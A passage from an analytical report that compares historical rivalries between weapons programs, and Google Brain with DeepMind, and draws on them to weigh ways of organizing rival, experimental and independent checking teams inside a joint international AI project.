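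The change was less sudden than it looked. According to Cai's sources, Hassabis had handed most of Gemini's management to his deputies soon after the project started. Kavukcuoglu had overseen model development for more than a year. In 2025 Pichai had made him Google's chief AI architect, responsible for putting Gemini into the company's products, and he had moved from London to Mountain View. Even before that, he had been the main contact between DeepMind and Google Cloud. Senior people in the cloud division expected his promotion to ease the tension over chips.

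Brin, who held no executive title, had been urging employees to move faster, including hundreds at a meeting in April. He has also used his influence as co-founder to steer resources toward particular areas, including AI that can improve itself. Gemini's project leaders therefore had to satisfy several powerful people with different priorities, which may help explain their disputes over compute. Google named Kavukcuoglu as the one person with the final say on DeepMind's major decisions.

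Three DeepMind engineers told Fortune that the reshuffle moved power from London to California and cost the laboratory some of its independence. Google disputed that. A spokesperson said DeepMind would keep its research freedom and its own leadership, much of which, including Hassabis, would stay in London. Google did move several nontechnical teams from DeepMind into its corporate structure. *从研究实验室到AI产品工厂，DeepMind正在改变谷歌* ("From Research Laboratory to AI Product Factory, DeepMind Is Changing Google"), a 2026 article from the Chinese technology outlet 凤凰网科技, notes that Google has also folded several AI product teams into DeepMind over the past few years.

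### Gemini 4

Google presented its next large model, Gemini 4 Argon, on September 30, at first only to a small group of cybersecurity partners. The model scored 53 on the Intelligence Index, which the testing company Artificial Analysis compiles from several tests (Artificial Analysis, *Gemini 4 Argon*, 2026). That was level with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 23 points above Google's last model of that class. Bloomberg reported that some employees who had tried it were disappointed, but Google called the report inaccurate. Google opened the model to everyone on October 13 (Kavukcuoglu, *Gemini 4 Argon*, 2026).

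Google released Gemini 4 Carbon on October 28, and it took first place on the index. Artificial Analysis also ranked it second among AI coding agents, behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, and remarked on the improvement because coding had long been a weakness for Google. Carbon held first place for about three weeks. On November 18 Google released Gemini 4 Neon, its fourth model in seven weeks, which scored slightly higher than Carbon at a lower cost per task. By then OpenAI and Anthropic had also released new models, and Artificial Analysis ranked Neon third, behind GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2.

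The new pace is a sharp change for Google, which had gone more than seven months without releasing a model above its Flash class. The August reorganization can explain only part of it. Argon came out eight weeks after the reorganization was announced, and Google had said by early August that it was already training Gemini 4. Kavukcuoglu was also in charge of Gemini during the delays. The laboratory had made coding a priority earlier as well. One engineer told Fortune in August that it was already a "big focus."

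## What the cases have in common and where they differ

Google's executives could have merged Brain and DeepMind, or closed one of them, in any year after 2014, but they waited until a competitor alarmed them. Sponsors in several other cases also put off choosing, with very different consequences. The table lists the answers to the first section's five questions for all seven cases.

| Case | Time to a working system | Cost of duplication | Information between rivals | Who chose, and when | External race |
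|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German missiles and reactors | V-1 about 2 years, V-2 8 years, no working reactor | A second missile; uranium and heavy water split between two groups | Reactor results circulated but changed little | Nobody; a 1943 commission kept both missiles | World war |
| Los Alamos and Livermore | Polaris warhead, 4 years | A second laboratory, $55 million a year by 1958 | Shared disappointing test results, competed on designs | The government, one warhead at a time, after nuclear tests | Soviet Union until 1991 |
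| Thor and Jupiter | Thor 2 years 10 months, Jupiter 4 years 8 months | Second set of tests, tooling and training | Some, but the Air Force was slow to copy the Army's methods | Nobody; both went into production | Soviet missiles, then Sputnik |
| Atlas and Titan | Atlas about 5½ years, Titan I about 6½ | Second missile, factory and bases, less the parts Atlas could use | Monthly meetings, exchanged parts | Schriever's office kept both | Soviet missiles |
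| Soviet Moon program | None; the N1 failed four times | Rival rocket designs; test stands and engineers busy elsewhere | Glushko refused to cooperate | A commission in 1962, but the loser ignored it | Apollo until 1969 |
| Fighter fly-offs | F-16 8½ years, F-22 and F-35 about 19 | A second set of prototypes | Companies worked apart; the sponsor saw both results | The sponsor, about 3 to 5 years after the contracts | Soviet Union until 1991 |
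| Brain and DeepMind | Both had large language models by early 2022; Gemini came 8 months after the merger | Chips split between two groups | Published papers, some movement of staff | Google's executives, by merger, after 9 years | OpenAI, urgent from late 2022 |

The times can't be used to rank the cases, because building a pilotless bomb and building a Moon rocket are different jobs. Comparing what the second team added in each case is more useful.

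### More approaches or harder work

A second team can help by trying a different design or by making the first team hurry. One way to separate the two effects is to ask whether the benefit would have appeared if neither team had known about the other.

By that test, the cases contain good evidence for variety. Heisenberg's team copied Diebner's cubes, the Air Force planned to adopt Jupiter's type of nose cone, and the Navy developed a fighter from the losing YF-17. In each case somebody chose a design from another team's program, and that choice is more convincing evidence than a participant's opinion. But the benefit usually went to a later product or a different customer. Heisenberg's team used the cubes only in the last months of the war, and Google had already trained PaLM when DeepMind published Chinchilla.

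Pursuing a second approach brings the first result sooner only if the second is faster or the first fails. This happened in two of the cases. The V-1 reached the front about three months before the V-2, although the Luftwaffe had started it six years later. The Army put a satellite into orbit about six weeks before Vanguard, the rocket the government had chosen in 1955. In the other cases, the backup did not bring the first result sooner. Thor and Atlas worked, and the Soviet government had already stopped both rival rockets that might have replaced the N1 by the time it first flew and failed.

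The evidence that rivals work harder is mostly testimony. For example, nearly everyone RAND interviewed about prototypes said contractors were more responsive while they still had a competitor. Wood describes a 1951 episode in which rivalry changed what the Air Force worked on, though it does not show that anyone worked faster. The Air Force wanted to bomb targets deep inside the Soviet Union and had resisted planning nuclear attacks on Soviet troops advancing across Europe. It gave in after General Lauris Norstad realized that the Army and Navy would develop nuclear weapons for that job if the Air Force neglected it.

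Competition leads teams to promise more. Lin's *On Optimism About New Military Technologies* (2026) attributes inflated forecasts partly to competition between services and to program managers who misstate their projects' prospects to win money. The V-2 arrived three years later than its engineers had promised, the rushed first Thor exploded on its stand, and Livermore's first Polaris warhead fell well short of the yield Teller had promised. When two rival teams bring their dates forward, their sponsor may be seeing more optimistic forecasts rather than faster work.

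### Which conditions mattered

A shared budget affected rivals differently from a shared shortage. Eisenhower held down total military spending in the 1950s, so more money for one service meant less for the others. The Cato Institute (2013), a think tank, reports that the Air Force's budget grew from $11.5 billion in 1954 to $18.6 billion in 1960, essentially at the Army's and Navy's expense. *Bad Idea*, a commentary from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, says this gave the services a reason to expose flaws in each other's programs. From the 1960s each service received a steadier share, and all of them gained more by asking together for a larger total. Harvey Sapolsky, an MIT political scientist who wrote a history of Polaris, thinks the old arrangement was healthier. In an essay summarized in The Wilson Quarterly's *Let 'Em Fight*, he says a very tight budget and "a few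 smart rivals" best encourage candor and creativity.

A tight budget may therefore do some good. A shortage of heavy water, rocket test stands or AI chips is different because the sponsor cannot quickly buy more, and whatever one team uses is unavailable to the other.

The cost of a full attempt matters relative to the sponsor's resources. The American government could pay for Titan without any apparent delay to Atlas. The Soviet government spent less than half of what Korolev thought a single landing would require, while also paying for his competitors' designs. At Google the cost of an attempt rose during the rivalry. The company could support two laboratories when the largest training runs were small, but by 2023 Hassabis thought it lacked the chips for two frontier projects. In terms of the budget-splitting formula, returns to scale had probably increased.

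Differences between the approaches better protected the sponsor against the failure of any one of them, but made them harder to compare. Titan was a safer backup for Atlas than Jupiter was for Thor, because Jupiter and Thor used the same engine. Speer's commission had to weigh a cheap flying bomb against an expensive rocket, and perhaps no trial could have ranked them. Thor and Jupiter were similar enough to compare easily, but the Americans still did not choose between them.

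An objective test helped when the sponsor had committed to act on the result. Los Alamos and Livermore accepted nuclear tests, and companies accept fly-offs, because a contract follows. Wood also treats battle as a test. During the retreat from the Chosin Reservoir in Korea, Marine units fared better than Army units, which Wood attributes to the Marines' discipline, supply dumps and habit of digging in each night. In Vietnam the Army preferred to hunt enemy forces while the Marines tried to protect villages. American strategy moved toward the Marines' approach only after repeated failures, so even a war did not make the sponsor act on the result quickly. These comparisons are rough because the two services did not fight under identical conditions.

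Sponsors that did not choose between rival teams could still get their weapons. Germany got both the V-1 and the V-2, the United States got Thor and Jupiter, and the Soviet Union got both the SS-17 and the SS-19. Each sponsor paid twice, but each team had enough resources to finish its own missile. Delay was more likely when rivals depended on the same scarce people or materials and nobody enforced a choice between them. This was true of the German reactor groups, the N1 and Google's early language models, all of which were late or failed. Each case also has another explanation, such as the small scale of the German reactor work, the late Soviet start and Google Brain's trouble concentrating its own chips. Three cases that differ in so many other ways cannot settle whether this combination caused the delays and failures, but it is the most plausible way for internal rivalry to slow a program.

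### What drives military innovation

Scholars of military innovation disagree about whether this kind of rivalry is the main force behind new weapons and ways of fighting. Barry Posen's *The Sources of Military Doctrine* (1984) compared Britain, France and Germany between the world wars and argued that a foreign threat alarms civilian leaders, who then push the armed forces to change. As Griffin explains, these civilians need help from creative insiders, whom Posen called "mavericks".

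Stephen Rosen's *Winning the Next War* (1991) places the decisive struggle within a single service, where officers with a new idea of how to win have to defeat colleagues who prefer the old one. According to Haelig, in *Contemporary American Military Innovation*, Rosen thinks peacetime innovation needs senior officers who create paths to promotion for younger officers with the new skills. The process is slow and involves little direction from civilians. Small Wars Journal's *Shaping the Modern Adaptation and Innovation Model* (2026) revisits Rosen's claim that major changes mostly happen in peacetime and can take decades, while war favors smaller adaptations.

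Sapolsky focuses mainly on rivalry between services. In *Turf battles*, a letter to a magazine, Sapolsky wrote that competing services reveal information about each other that "jointness", the Pentagon's word for cooperation between them, suppresses. Civilians also gain leverage they otherwise lack in dealing with generals and admirals.

The missile programs offer some support for both Posen and Rosen. Atlas fits Posen fairly well, because the Air Force funded it modestly until Trevor Gardner, a civilian official, pushed for it and the service made it urgent in 1954. Minuteman fits Rosen, because it came from inside Schriever's organization and displaced the missiles that his other officers were building. Haelig cites a 1994 study by Bradd Hayes, a Navy captain, who compared several cases and concluded that "no one theory of innovation proved dominant". There is more agreement about money.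 The Niskanen Center reports little evidence that larger total budgets cause innovation, and a review on the page of Rosen's publisher says he found that innovation is no harder when budgets are tight.

Clare, in *Delegate to Innovate*, disagrees with Sapolsky more directly, blaming delay and rising costs on scattered authority and competing institutional pressures. Clare wants individual leaders to have the authority to plan and act. The two views can be reconciled, because Sapolsky's advice concerns how many services compete and Clare's concerns how each program is run. Schriever, for example, had unusual control over the Air Force's missiles while the Army competed with him from outside.

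### Polaris and Trident II

*The politics of innovative military doctrine* (Cote, 1996), a doctoral thesis that Sapolsky supervised, tests the three theories most directly. It compares two missiles the Navy built for its submarines, Polaris in the 1950s and Trident II in the 1980s. In both periods, national leaders worried that a Soviet attack could destroy the Air Force's land-based nuclear weapons. Cote judges both Navy missiles superior to the bombers and land-based missiles of their time, but only Polaris changed American nuclear doctrine.

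Cote attributes the difference to relations between the services. In the 1950s the Navy was competing fiercely with the Air Force and offered Polaris as an alternative to land-based weapons. The Air Force's weapons then became harder to destroy, and Cote finds a "strong causal link" between the rivalry and this improvement. By the time of Trident II the services routinely cooperated, and the Navy presented its missile as a complement to the Air Force's. No similar improvement followed, though Cote calls the link in this case a "somewhat weaker correlation".

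The Navy's conduct in the 1950s supports much of this. Its bureaus of aeronautics and ordnance at first refused to develop a ballistic missile, then quarreled over which should control one. In November 1955 Admiral Arleigh Burke, the new head of the Navy, bypassed both by creating a Special Projects Office under Rear Admiral William Raborn. A letter from Burke gave Raborn's work priority over every other Navy program. Eisenhower would pay for only four ballistic missile programs, and there were already four (Atlas, Titan, Thor and Jupiter), so the Navy joined the Army's Jupiter program. A year later Raborn persuaded the Secretary of Defense to back a smaller solid-fuel missile, which was estimated to save about $500 million. The Navy had to offer something its competitors could not, and it did so after Burke had ended the rivalry between its bureaus.

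Some accounts overstate the case for competition. Wood writes that the early success of Minuteman caused the Navy to cut delays in Polaris, but Polaris went to sea in November 1960, before Minuteman first flew in 1961. The Navy also faced other pressures. Killian's panel of scientists had called for a ship-based missile before the Navy's leaders wanted one, and Sputnik brought the deployment date forward. Both fit Posen's theory.

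Trident II raises a harder objection. CSIS, drawing on Cote, argues that harmony between the services kept the Navy from using the accuracy of its new missiles to attack the Air Force's budget. But the Navy's missile office had not asked for that accuracy. In 1974 Secretary of Defense James Schlesinger wanted missiles that could destroy protected military targets with few warheads. The office had spent years designing missiles to survive a Soviet attack and strike cities in return, and that November it published a booklet promoting Trident without mentioning accuracy. Congress refused to fund a second version of Trident and gave the Air Force money for a new missile instead. Even after this loss to a rival service, the Navy changed course only under pressure. Congress paid for work on accuracy in 1975, and Schlesinger met the office's director to press for more. Habit within the office explains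 the Navy's reluctance at least as well as harmony between the services does.

Cote's subject is also doctrine, and his comparison of Polaris and Trident II provides little evidence about speed. The Navy had Polaris on patrol within four years of approval, but Sputnik had hurried that program. Trident II, which had no comparable push, entered service in 1990, about 15 years after the accuracy work began. Cote argues that civilian leaders can manipulate competition between services to bring about new doctrine. That would combine two of the theories, since a foreign threat could give civilians a motive to change doctrine and rivalry could give them the means.

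### Does internal rivalry need an external race?

Domestic rivalries can continue without a foreign enemy. According to the encyclopedia entry *Rivalry, Interservice*, rivalry among the American military services has been most intense just after major wars, when budgets shrink faster than the forces do, and it revived after the Cold War. It is less clear that such rivalry produces much. The Niskanen Center describes military doctrine in the 1990s as stagnant, and argues that officials should have given military leaders fewer chances to unite against civilian attempts at change.

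The weapons laboratories come closest to an experiment on how outside pressure affects rivalry. After the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, the government kept both laboratories. They still competed for money, but their only formal design contest in the next 15 years led to no warhead. Nuclear testing, which had been used to judge their designs, ended in 1992, so nobody can say whether losing the tests or losing the Soviet threat mattered more. Tension with Russia and China has since brought back work on new warheads, but the government has mostly assigned these to one laboratory or the other without a contest.

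Rivalry between competing airframes ended when the Air Force chose the F-16 and, later, the F-22, but the F-16 entered service much sooner after its selection. It did so during the Cold War, whereas the Soviet Union collapsed soon after the Air Force chose the F-22. The F-22's complexity explains part of the difference, but the Air Force also had less reason to hurry.

After Sputnik was launched in October 1957, by contrast, pressure from abroad changed the government's decisions while the rivalry at home stayed the same. The Army and Air Force quarreled over the same missiles in the weeks before and after the launch, but the government now ordered Thor and Jupiter into production and told the Army to prepare a satellite launch. The pressure also brought money and permission, so it would be wrong to attribute its whole effect to people working harder.

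Google is harder to interpret because it merged its laboratories only five months after ChatGPT appeared. The period since the merger is more useful. Google had one laboratory and strong competitors throughout, but it first missed its own release dates and then released four Gemini 4 models in quick succession. Rivalry between Brain and DeepMind cannot explain the change of pace because it had ended three years earlier, and competition with OpenAI and Anthropic does not explain it well because it was intense both before and after. Technical trouble and management decisions can matter more than either kind of rivalry.

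### What a sponsor can do that separate states cannot

A sponsor can order one rival team to show its results to another, a power no government has over a foreign competitor. Schriever did so every month, and the American weapons laboratories studied each other's failed tests. The Soviet government, by contrast, did not publicly acknowledge its Moon landing program until 1989. But rivals under one sponsor also withhold information, sometimes from the sponsor itself. Wood notes that the American service chiefs refused to give the Secretary of Defense records of their discussions about weapons purchases and strategy.

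Unlike a country competing with a foreign rival, the sponsor of competing teams can also stop the loser. Wilson and McElroy could have cancelled Jupiter but did not, Speer did not cancel the V-1 or the V-2, and Brezhnev paid for two similar missiles because he could not decide between their designers. Losing teams had patrons and sometimes other customers, which made them harder to stop. Sponsors can also avoid the decision less conspicuously by dividing money evenly, and both Wood and CSIS find that the American services and their civilian leaders have done this for decades. Stopping a team early is also risky. If the AEC had closed Livermore in 1954, it would have lost the Polaris warhead.

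A sponsor can avoid naming a loser by merging the rivals, as the Soviet government did in 1974 with Korolev's old bureau and Glushko's, but it can then no longer compare them. Wood cites the economist William Niskanen, who predicted in 1975 that combining competing agencies would raise their total budget for the same output. Niskanen's strongest evidence was the joining of the Army and Navy in one department.

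Sponsors used their power to set common safety rules less than their other powers. *Artificial Intelligence Meets Bureaucratic Politics*, from Georgetown University's research center CSET, argues that Cold War turf battles wasted time and money and created new dangers in the command and control of nuclear weapons. It warns that AI could set off similar disputes.

Rival states can agree on rules but have no superior to enforce them, as laboratories and services within one government do. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped nuclear tests in 1958, but the Soviet Union resumed them in 1961. When the American government ended its own testing in 1992, neither Los Alamos nor Livermore could decide to continue. The Secretary of Defense had the same kind of authority over the Thor and Jupiter missile programs. The Army tested Jupiter much more thoroughly on the ground than the Air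 Force tested Thor. The Secretary could have ordered both services to meet the Army's standard, but the Defense Department let each follow its own.

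## Ways to organize teams inside a joint international AI project

The governing board of a joint AI project could order every team to meet one testing standard, as the Secretary of Defense could have done with Thor and Jupiter, but only if the member states had given the board that power. Published proposals cover in some detail which states would join, how they would vote and who would own the results. They give much less detail on how the project's own teams would divide the work, share results and settle arguments.

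### Published proposals

Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, propose the most centralized version. One institution would have the sole right to develop advanced AI, in a single, highly secure facility, and member states would ban training runs above a set amount of compute everywhere else. Its scientists would work in separate compartments and agree not to join similar projects after leaving. Hausenloy and colleagues admit that a diversity of research groups would probably make safety research faster. Their fallback is a network of fewer than ten coordinated laboratories, each with its own scientific direction, though the network would be harder to secure. The proposal does not cover the criteria for promoting scientists or who would settle disagreements between groups.

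Of the several plans named after CERN, the particle physics laboratory that European states run together, *Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detail on internal organization. It starts from the model of ARPA, the US agency that created the forerunner of the internet. After a three-month trial in which independent experts examined the plan, each Programme Director would get money and wide freedom to work on one hard problem for five to seven years. The institution would run many of these programs at once, and Petropoulos and colleagues think it would be worthwhile even if only about a tenth reached their goals. Most programs would be networks of outside universities and companies, while in-house teams would handle sensitive work and the scaling of large models. At least 25 percent of compute and staff spending would go to basic research, because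 resources might otherwise shift to work with quicker results.

In the plan by Petropoulos and colleagues, the Executive Director would make the final decisions inside the organization. A board of politicians from the member countries would decide the largest questions by weighted vote, with advice from two independent expert boards. A program that hid information without a clear security reason could lose its funding. The plan does not describe any competition between programs with the same goal.

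Forethought, a research organization, prefers the model of Intelsat, through which the United States and its allies built the first global satellite communications network. According to its paper *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), an American company called COMSAT managed the system and chose other companies to build the satellites through competitive bidding. Members' companies received contracts in proportion to their country's investment only if their price and quality were competitive. All members had free access to the technical data. The United States began with about 60 percent of the votes, but important decisions needed another 12.5 percentage points from other members. If members could not agree on a budget or contract within 60 days, 8.5 points from other members were enough. Canada, Australia and Japan together held exactly that share, so Europe could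 not block these decisions indefinitely.

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) sketches the same arrangement for AI. The project would hire "one or more companies", such as Anthropic or OpenAI, and pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than they would otherwise attempt. The United States would have 52 percent of the votes, and choosing a contractor would require two thirds. The sketch does not cover how several contractors would compete or whether they would have to show each other their results. In *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), Forethought explains that it wants members other than the United States to influence only a few decisions, and that it does not currently plan to take most of this work further.

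*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) is written for countries that have AI talent but cannot match the United States or China alone. It suggests a few shared facilities, many small exploratory efforts and "a few, but diverse" large projects, with appointed leaders free to run them. Members could share pre-training, the first and longest stage of training. Taylor and Tan, in *Public AI is the new multilateralism*, call a similar idea an "Airbus for AI". In the version printed in the Taipei Times (2025), one international laboratory would pre-train a family of open models and give them away.

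*The Moonshot* (Leicht, 2026) argues that a joint international AI project should copy the structure of today's successful AI companies, because no other structure has produced a frontier model. One powerful leadership group would run the project and absorb teams from firms such as Mistral without preserving the firms themselves. Each government would appoint a "czar" to deal with the project, and the czars would stay out of technical work. Leicht guesses that the project would cost $500 billion over four years.

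Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* reports that European governments have agreed to open a European Future AI Lab in the second quarter of 2027, with just over €1 billion at first. That is much less than the €30 billion to €35 billion that Petropoulos and colleagues estimated their institution would need in its first three years. The lab could run many experiments with €1 billion, but it could not pay for two rival teams at the frontier.

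### Five designs and four practical questions

The proposals allow at least five ways of organizing the teams. No proposal answers all four questions in the table, so each entry gives the answer that seems to fit that design best.

| Design | Who controls compute | Who sees results | What earns promotion | How a dispute ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One team, one training run | The director | Everyone on the team, within security limits | Work that goes into the run | The director decides |
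| Rival teams, then a downselect | The board, in equal shares until a fixed date | The board sees everything, and the teams share safety findings | Being on the winning team | Tests that the board chose in advance |
| Many small experiments, one large run | A small allocation group, then the leader of the run | Everyone, including the failures | Results that others can reproduce | A bigger experiment, then the leader of the run |
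| Builders and independent checkers | The director, except for a share reserved for the checkers | Checkers see everything, and builders see findings but not all the tests | For checkers, confirmed faults and thorough searches | The board decides, and release waits |
| National laboratories under a common board | The host states, within agreed quotas | Whatever the treaty requires them to share | Standing at home | The member states vote |

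### One team and one training run

Leicht's plan and the single MAGIC facility come close to this design. The director would choose the recipe for the next model, which is its structure, its mix of training data and the order of its training steps. The recipe could not change after a set date, and nearly all the compute would then go to the training run. A researcher who thought the recipe was wrong would have to persuade the director before that date or wait for the next model.

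Google has worked roughly this way since it merged Brain and DeepMind, and researchers outside the big run would probably be short of compute in a joint project too. But the joint project would differ from Google in two ways. If member states had banned large training runs elsewhere, people with an unpopular idea could not leave and test it at scale in a startup. A project with a legal monopoly would also have no competitors whose better models could show that it had fallen behind.

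### Rival teams with a downselect

The project could hire two companies, or set up two teams of its own, and give them equal compute for perhaps a year. Each would train a medium-sized model. The project's board would run the same tests on both models and give the winner the rest of the compute.

A fly-off, in which rival teams build prototypes and the buyer picks one, suits AI better than aircraft in one respect. Researchers can predict a large model's performance fairly well from smaller ones, as DeepMind did with Chinchilla, so a prototype need not cost much. But losing would be worse for an AI team. The Navy took up Northrop's losing fighter design, whereas an AI team that lost inside a monopoly would have no other customer, and so would have strong reason to ask its home government to overturn the result.

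The board might also be unable to choose. In Forethought's sketch, the United States has 52 percent of the votes and the other founding members together have 15 percent. Their combined 67 percent is barely the two thirds needed to pick a contractor. If every share carried a vote, one founding member could block the choice unless later members made up the difference. The board might then keep both teams, as the Americans did with Thor and Jupiter. Lowering the threshold after 60 days, as at Intelsat, would make deadlock less likely. A stricter rule would give the compute to the team with the higher test score if the board had not voted by a fixed date.

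### Many small experiments feeding one large run

Abecassis and colleagues come closest to this design, although they want several large projects. A small group would quickly hand out modest amounts of compute, and researchers would enter every result in a common log. The project would retest a promising idea at ten times the size, and scale it up again if it still worked. Ideas that had passed these tests by the freeze date would go into the main run.

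Nelson recommended much the same for aircraft, but that prototype was a whole airplane. A small model is less informative because some problems appear only in large ones. Google Brain's market for chips is a closer comparison, except that here the leader of the run would move resources to the projects that worked. Petropoulos and colleagues would also hire "Systems Engineers" to carry ideas between programs, and note that DARPA (formerly ARPA) spent 7 to 9 percent of its research and development money on such people in 2017.

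Researchers would still compete to get their ideas into the training run, but those whose ideas were rejected would keep their jobs. But if promotion depended only on getting ideas adopted, people would oversell their results and leave failures out of the log. The project would also need to promote researchers who carefully showed that a popular idea did not work.

### Builders and independent checkers

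A separate team would test each model while the builders were still training it. It would need its own compute, a copy of the model's parameters, and the right to delay a release until the board had heard its objections.

The peer review between Los Alamos and Livermore is the obvious precedent for a separate checking team, but both laboratories also design warheads. Checkers who never trained a large model would gradually lose the skill to criticize one. To prevent this, the project could rotate staff between the teams or let the checkers train medium-sized models. Ramo-Wooldridge is in some ways a closer match, because it judged the Atlas and Titan missiles and built neither. However, it also coordinated the two programs and so shared responsibility for their schedules, and checkers should not have that responsibility.

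The expert boards in the CERN for AI plan would audit and advise, but a standing team with its own chips could do more. Governments may want more than advice. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, reports that the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission have called for mandatory testing of frontier AI and a possible international oversight body. Checkers employed by such a body would be more independent of the project but would probably have a harder time accessing unfinished models.

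### National laboratories under a common board

Each member would run its own laboratory, and a common board would set budgets and rules. The fallback version of MAGIC could easily turn into this arrangement if each state hosted one of the coordinated laboratories. Each host would physically control its chips, so the other members would want safeguards. Forethought suggests switches that would let the leaders of any founding member shut down the data centers. It also suggests encrypting the parameters of finished models and giving each founding member a part, so that nobody could use a model unless two thirds of them agreed. These measures could stop a state from seizing a model, but its engineers would still know how they built it.

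The nearest historical case is the rivalry between the Thor and Jupiter missiles, but the Secretary of Defense had the authority to cancel either one. A board of states could not close a laboratory if the host government refused, and that government could leave the project and keep the laboratory. If the sponsor has no power to choose between the teams, the arrangement is closer to a race between separate programs with a shared administration than to a rivalry within one program. Intelsat largely avoided this problem by having a single manager buy from whichever company made the best offer.

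### One compute budget, spent three ways

This example uses invented numbers to compare the first three designs. A project has 100 units of compute and must choose a recipe. Each recipe has a 30 percent chance of being good, meaning it gets twice as much from each unit of compute as an ordinary one. Nobody can tell which recipes are good without testing them. Any large run also has a 20 percent chance of failing completely. "Effective compute" is the compute in the run, doubled if the recipe is good.

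If the project puts all 100 units into one untested recipe, the average effective compute is 100 × (0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 2) = 130.

If two teams each train a different recipe with 50 units, the chance that at least one recipe is good rises to 51 percent. But the better of the two models averages only 50 × (0.49 × 1 + 0.51 × 2) = 75.5, because each run is half the size.

Suppose the project spends 1 unit on testing each of ten recipes and the other 90 on the one that tests best. There is a 97 percent chance that at least one of the ten is good. If the tests always identify a good recipe when there is one, the average result is about 177.

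| Plan | Average effective compute of the best model, if no run fails | Chance of at least one finished model |
|---|---|---|
| One run of 100 | 130 | 80% |
| Two runs of 50 | 76 | 96% |
| Ten experiments, then one run of 90, with reliable tests | 177 | 80% |
| The same, with tests that are informative half the time | 147 | 80% |
| The same, with tests that reveal nothing | 117 | 80% |

The experiments pay for themselves if the tests are informative more than about 22 percent of the time. That assumes ten genuinely different recipes.

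Two half-size runs give the weakest model on average, even if a good recipe is worth more, because splitting the budget halves the size of each run but less than doubles the chance of finding a good recipe. Splitting could still be better if extra compute brought diminishing returns. If each doubling of effective compute is worth the same amount, two runs lose one doubling and raise the chance of a good recipe by 21 percentage points. They are then better on average only if a good recipe is worth more than about 27 times an ordinary one in effective compute.

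The second run mainly reduces the chance of ending up with no model, from 20 percent to 4 percent. Even this drop probably overstates the benefit, because engineers save copies of a model during training and can usually go back to one when something goes wrong.

Halving a training run's budget also puts it behind the leading run. Abecassis and colleagues project that the leading run will cost $0.5 billion in 2025 and $6.6 billion in 2028, growing 2.4-fold a year, though they warn that the data behind such estimates are weak. At that rate, a run with half the money would be about nine and a half months behind. Real budgets also differ from the example because, as Leicht points out, experiments and the coding agents a laboratory runs for its own researchers need far more compute than the final pre-training run. Two complete rival teams would pay twice for many of the same experiments.

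### Whether rivals would cut corners or catch errors

Rival teams would probably cut corners if the project chose between them only on how capable their models were. If each team has twelve months and thorough safety testing takes two, a team that skips the testing gains two months to improve its model. A team that expects its rival to skip the testing will be tempted to do the same. The Air Force made a similar choice when it flew Thor for 16 months before completing a full-length firing on the ground.

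The board could remove much of the temptation by deciding for the teams how to use the two months. Both teams would stop training on the same day, and the checkers would then test both models. A model would have to meet a fixed standard before the board compared it with the other on anything else. The board would have to keep some of the tests secret, because each team would otherwise train its model specifically to do well on them.

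A fixed safety standard works better than ranking teams by the safety of their models, because under a ranking each team would gain by hiding its own faults. Under a fixed standard, a team that reports a fault early has time to fix it and still pass.

A second team is more likely to catch the first team's errors if it uses different methods and tools. Suppose the builders' own tests miss one serious fault in five. If the checkers also miss one in five, independently, one fault in 25 gets past both. If the checkers learned the same methods and use the same tools, they might miss half of what the builders missed, and then one in ten gets through. Abecassis and colleagues recommend shared pre-training to save compute, but every product built on the common base inherits any fault in it, and no team has an independently trained model to compare it with.

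### Paying people to find faults

Another way to use rivalry for safety is to reward people for finding faults in other teams' models. The simplest scheme is a bonus for each confirmed fault, but this works badly as models improve. As an invented example, suppose a careful search takes effort worth 1 unit to the checker and finds a serious fault, if there is one, 40 percent of the time. If half of all models contain such a fault, a search succeeds 20 percent of the time, and a bonus of 5 units covers the effort. If only one model in 20 contains a fault, a search succeeds 2 percent of the time, and the bonus has to be 50 units. A bonus set for early models would therefore give checkers little reason to search later, more powerful models carefully.

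The project could keep the checkers searching by planting faults in some of the copies it gave them. They would then find faults often enough for a modest bonus to motivate them. The board would also learn how good they were. If they found 8 of 20 planted faults, it would know not to rely much on a report of no faults. But planted faults have to resemble real ones, which is difficult when nobody knows what the next real one will look like.

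Bonuses also invite abuse. Checkers could report trivial faults as serious, so someone outside both teams would have to judge severity. In a contest with a downselect, a team could find a flaw in its rival's model and withhold it until the week of the decision, too late for the rival to fix it. The board could refuse to count any finding withheld for more than, say, two weeks. Builders should lose nothing by reporting their own faults.

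The prize for winning would still discourage rival teams from warning each other about flaws. Such a warning is a form of help, and large prizes discourage help in Drago and Garvey's model. Checkers who are not competing for the builders' prize have no such conflict, which favors a permanent checking team over two builders who review each other.

### Teams as proxies for member states

The cases in earlier sections show how easily a team acquires a patron. In a joint project, the patrons would be governments. If most of one team came from one country, a downselect would look like a defeat for that country, and reporting a fault in the team's model might look like a diplomatic attack. Petropoulos and colleagues warn that countries with much influence over program funding might favor projects that benefit their own industries, so they would keep the political board out of daily decisions. Leicht's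 czars have a similar purpose.

Security rules could still sort people by nationality even if politicians stayed out of the laboratory. MAGIC would divide its scientists into compartments and vet research before sharing it, even with researchers from member states. The CERN for AI plan would base outside partners' access on how far the institution trusted them. There are good reasons for both rules, but if citizens of one country could get clearance more easily, they would gradually come to dominate the most sensitive team without anyone having decided that they should.

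In Forethought's sketch, the United States would host half the compute and no contractor could win the contract without its votes, so an American contractor would probably do most of the building. America's allies would then have little influence over the work itself. This is close to what Forethought intends, since it thinks other members should constrain only major decisions.

Member countries could reduce rivalry between national teams by mixing nationalities in every team, paying staff from the project's own budget and giving team leaders fixed terms that governments could not shorten. They could also copy Intelsat's rule that a country's investment helps it win contracts only if its bids are competitive. That rule would be harder to apply to AI research, because the quality of research is harder to judge than the price of a satellite part.

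National suspicion could be useful in the checking team. A government that doubts the builders will want its own experts to examine the model, and will trust their report most. If every member sent people to the checking team, their differing loyalties would make it harder for any one government to bury a finding. Some of these people might pass secrets home. But governments would probably ask for this access anyway, and giving it to them through the checking team does less harm than letting each of them control a building team.

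### The best case for rivalry

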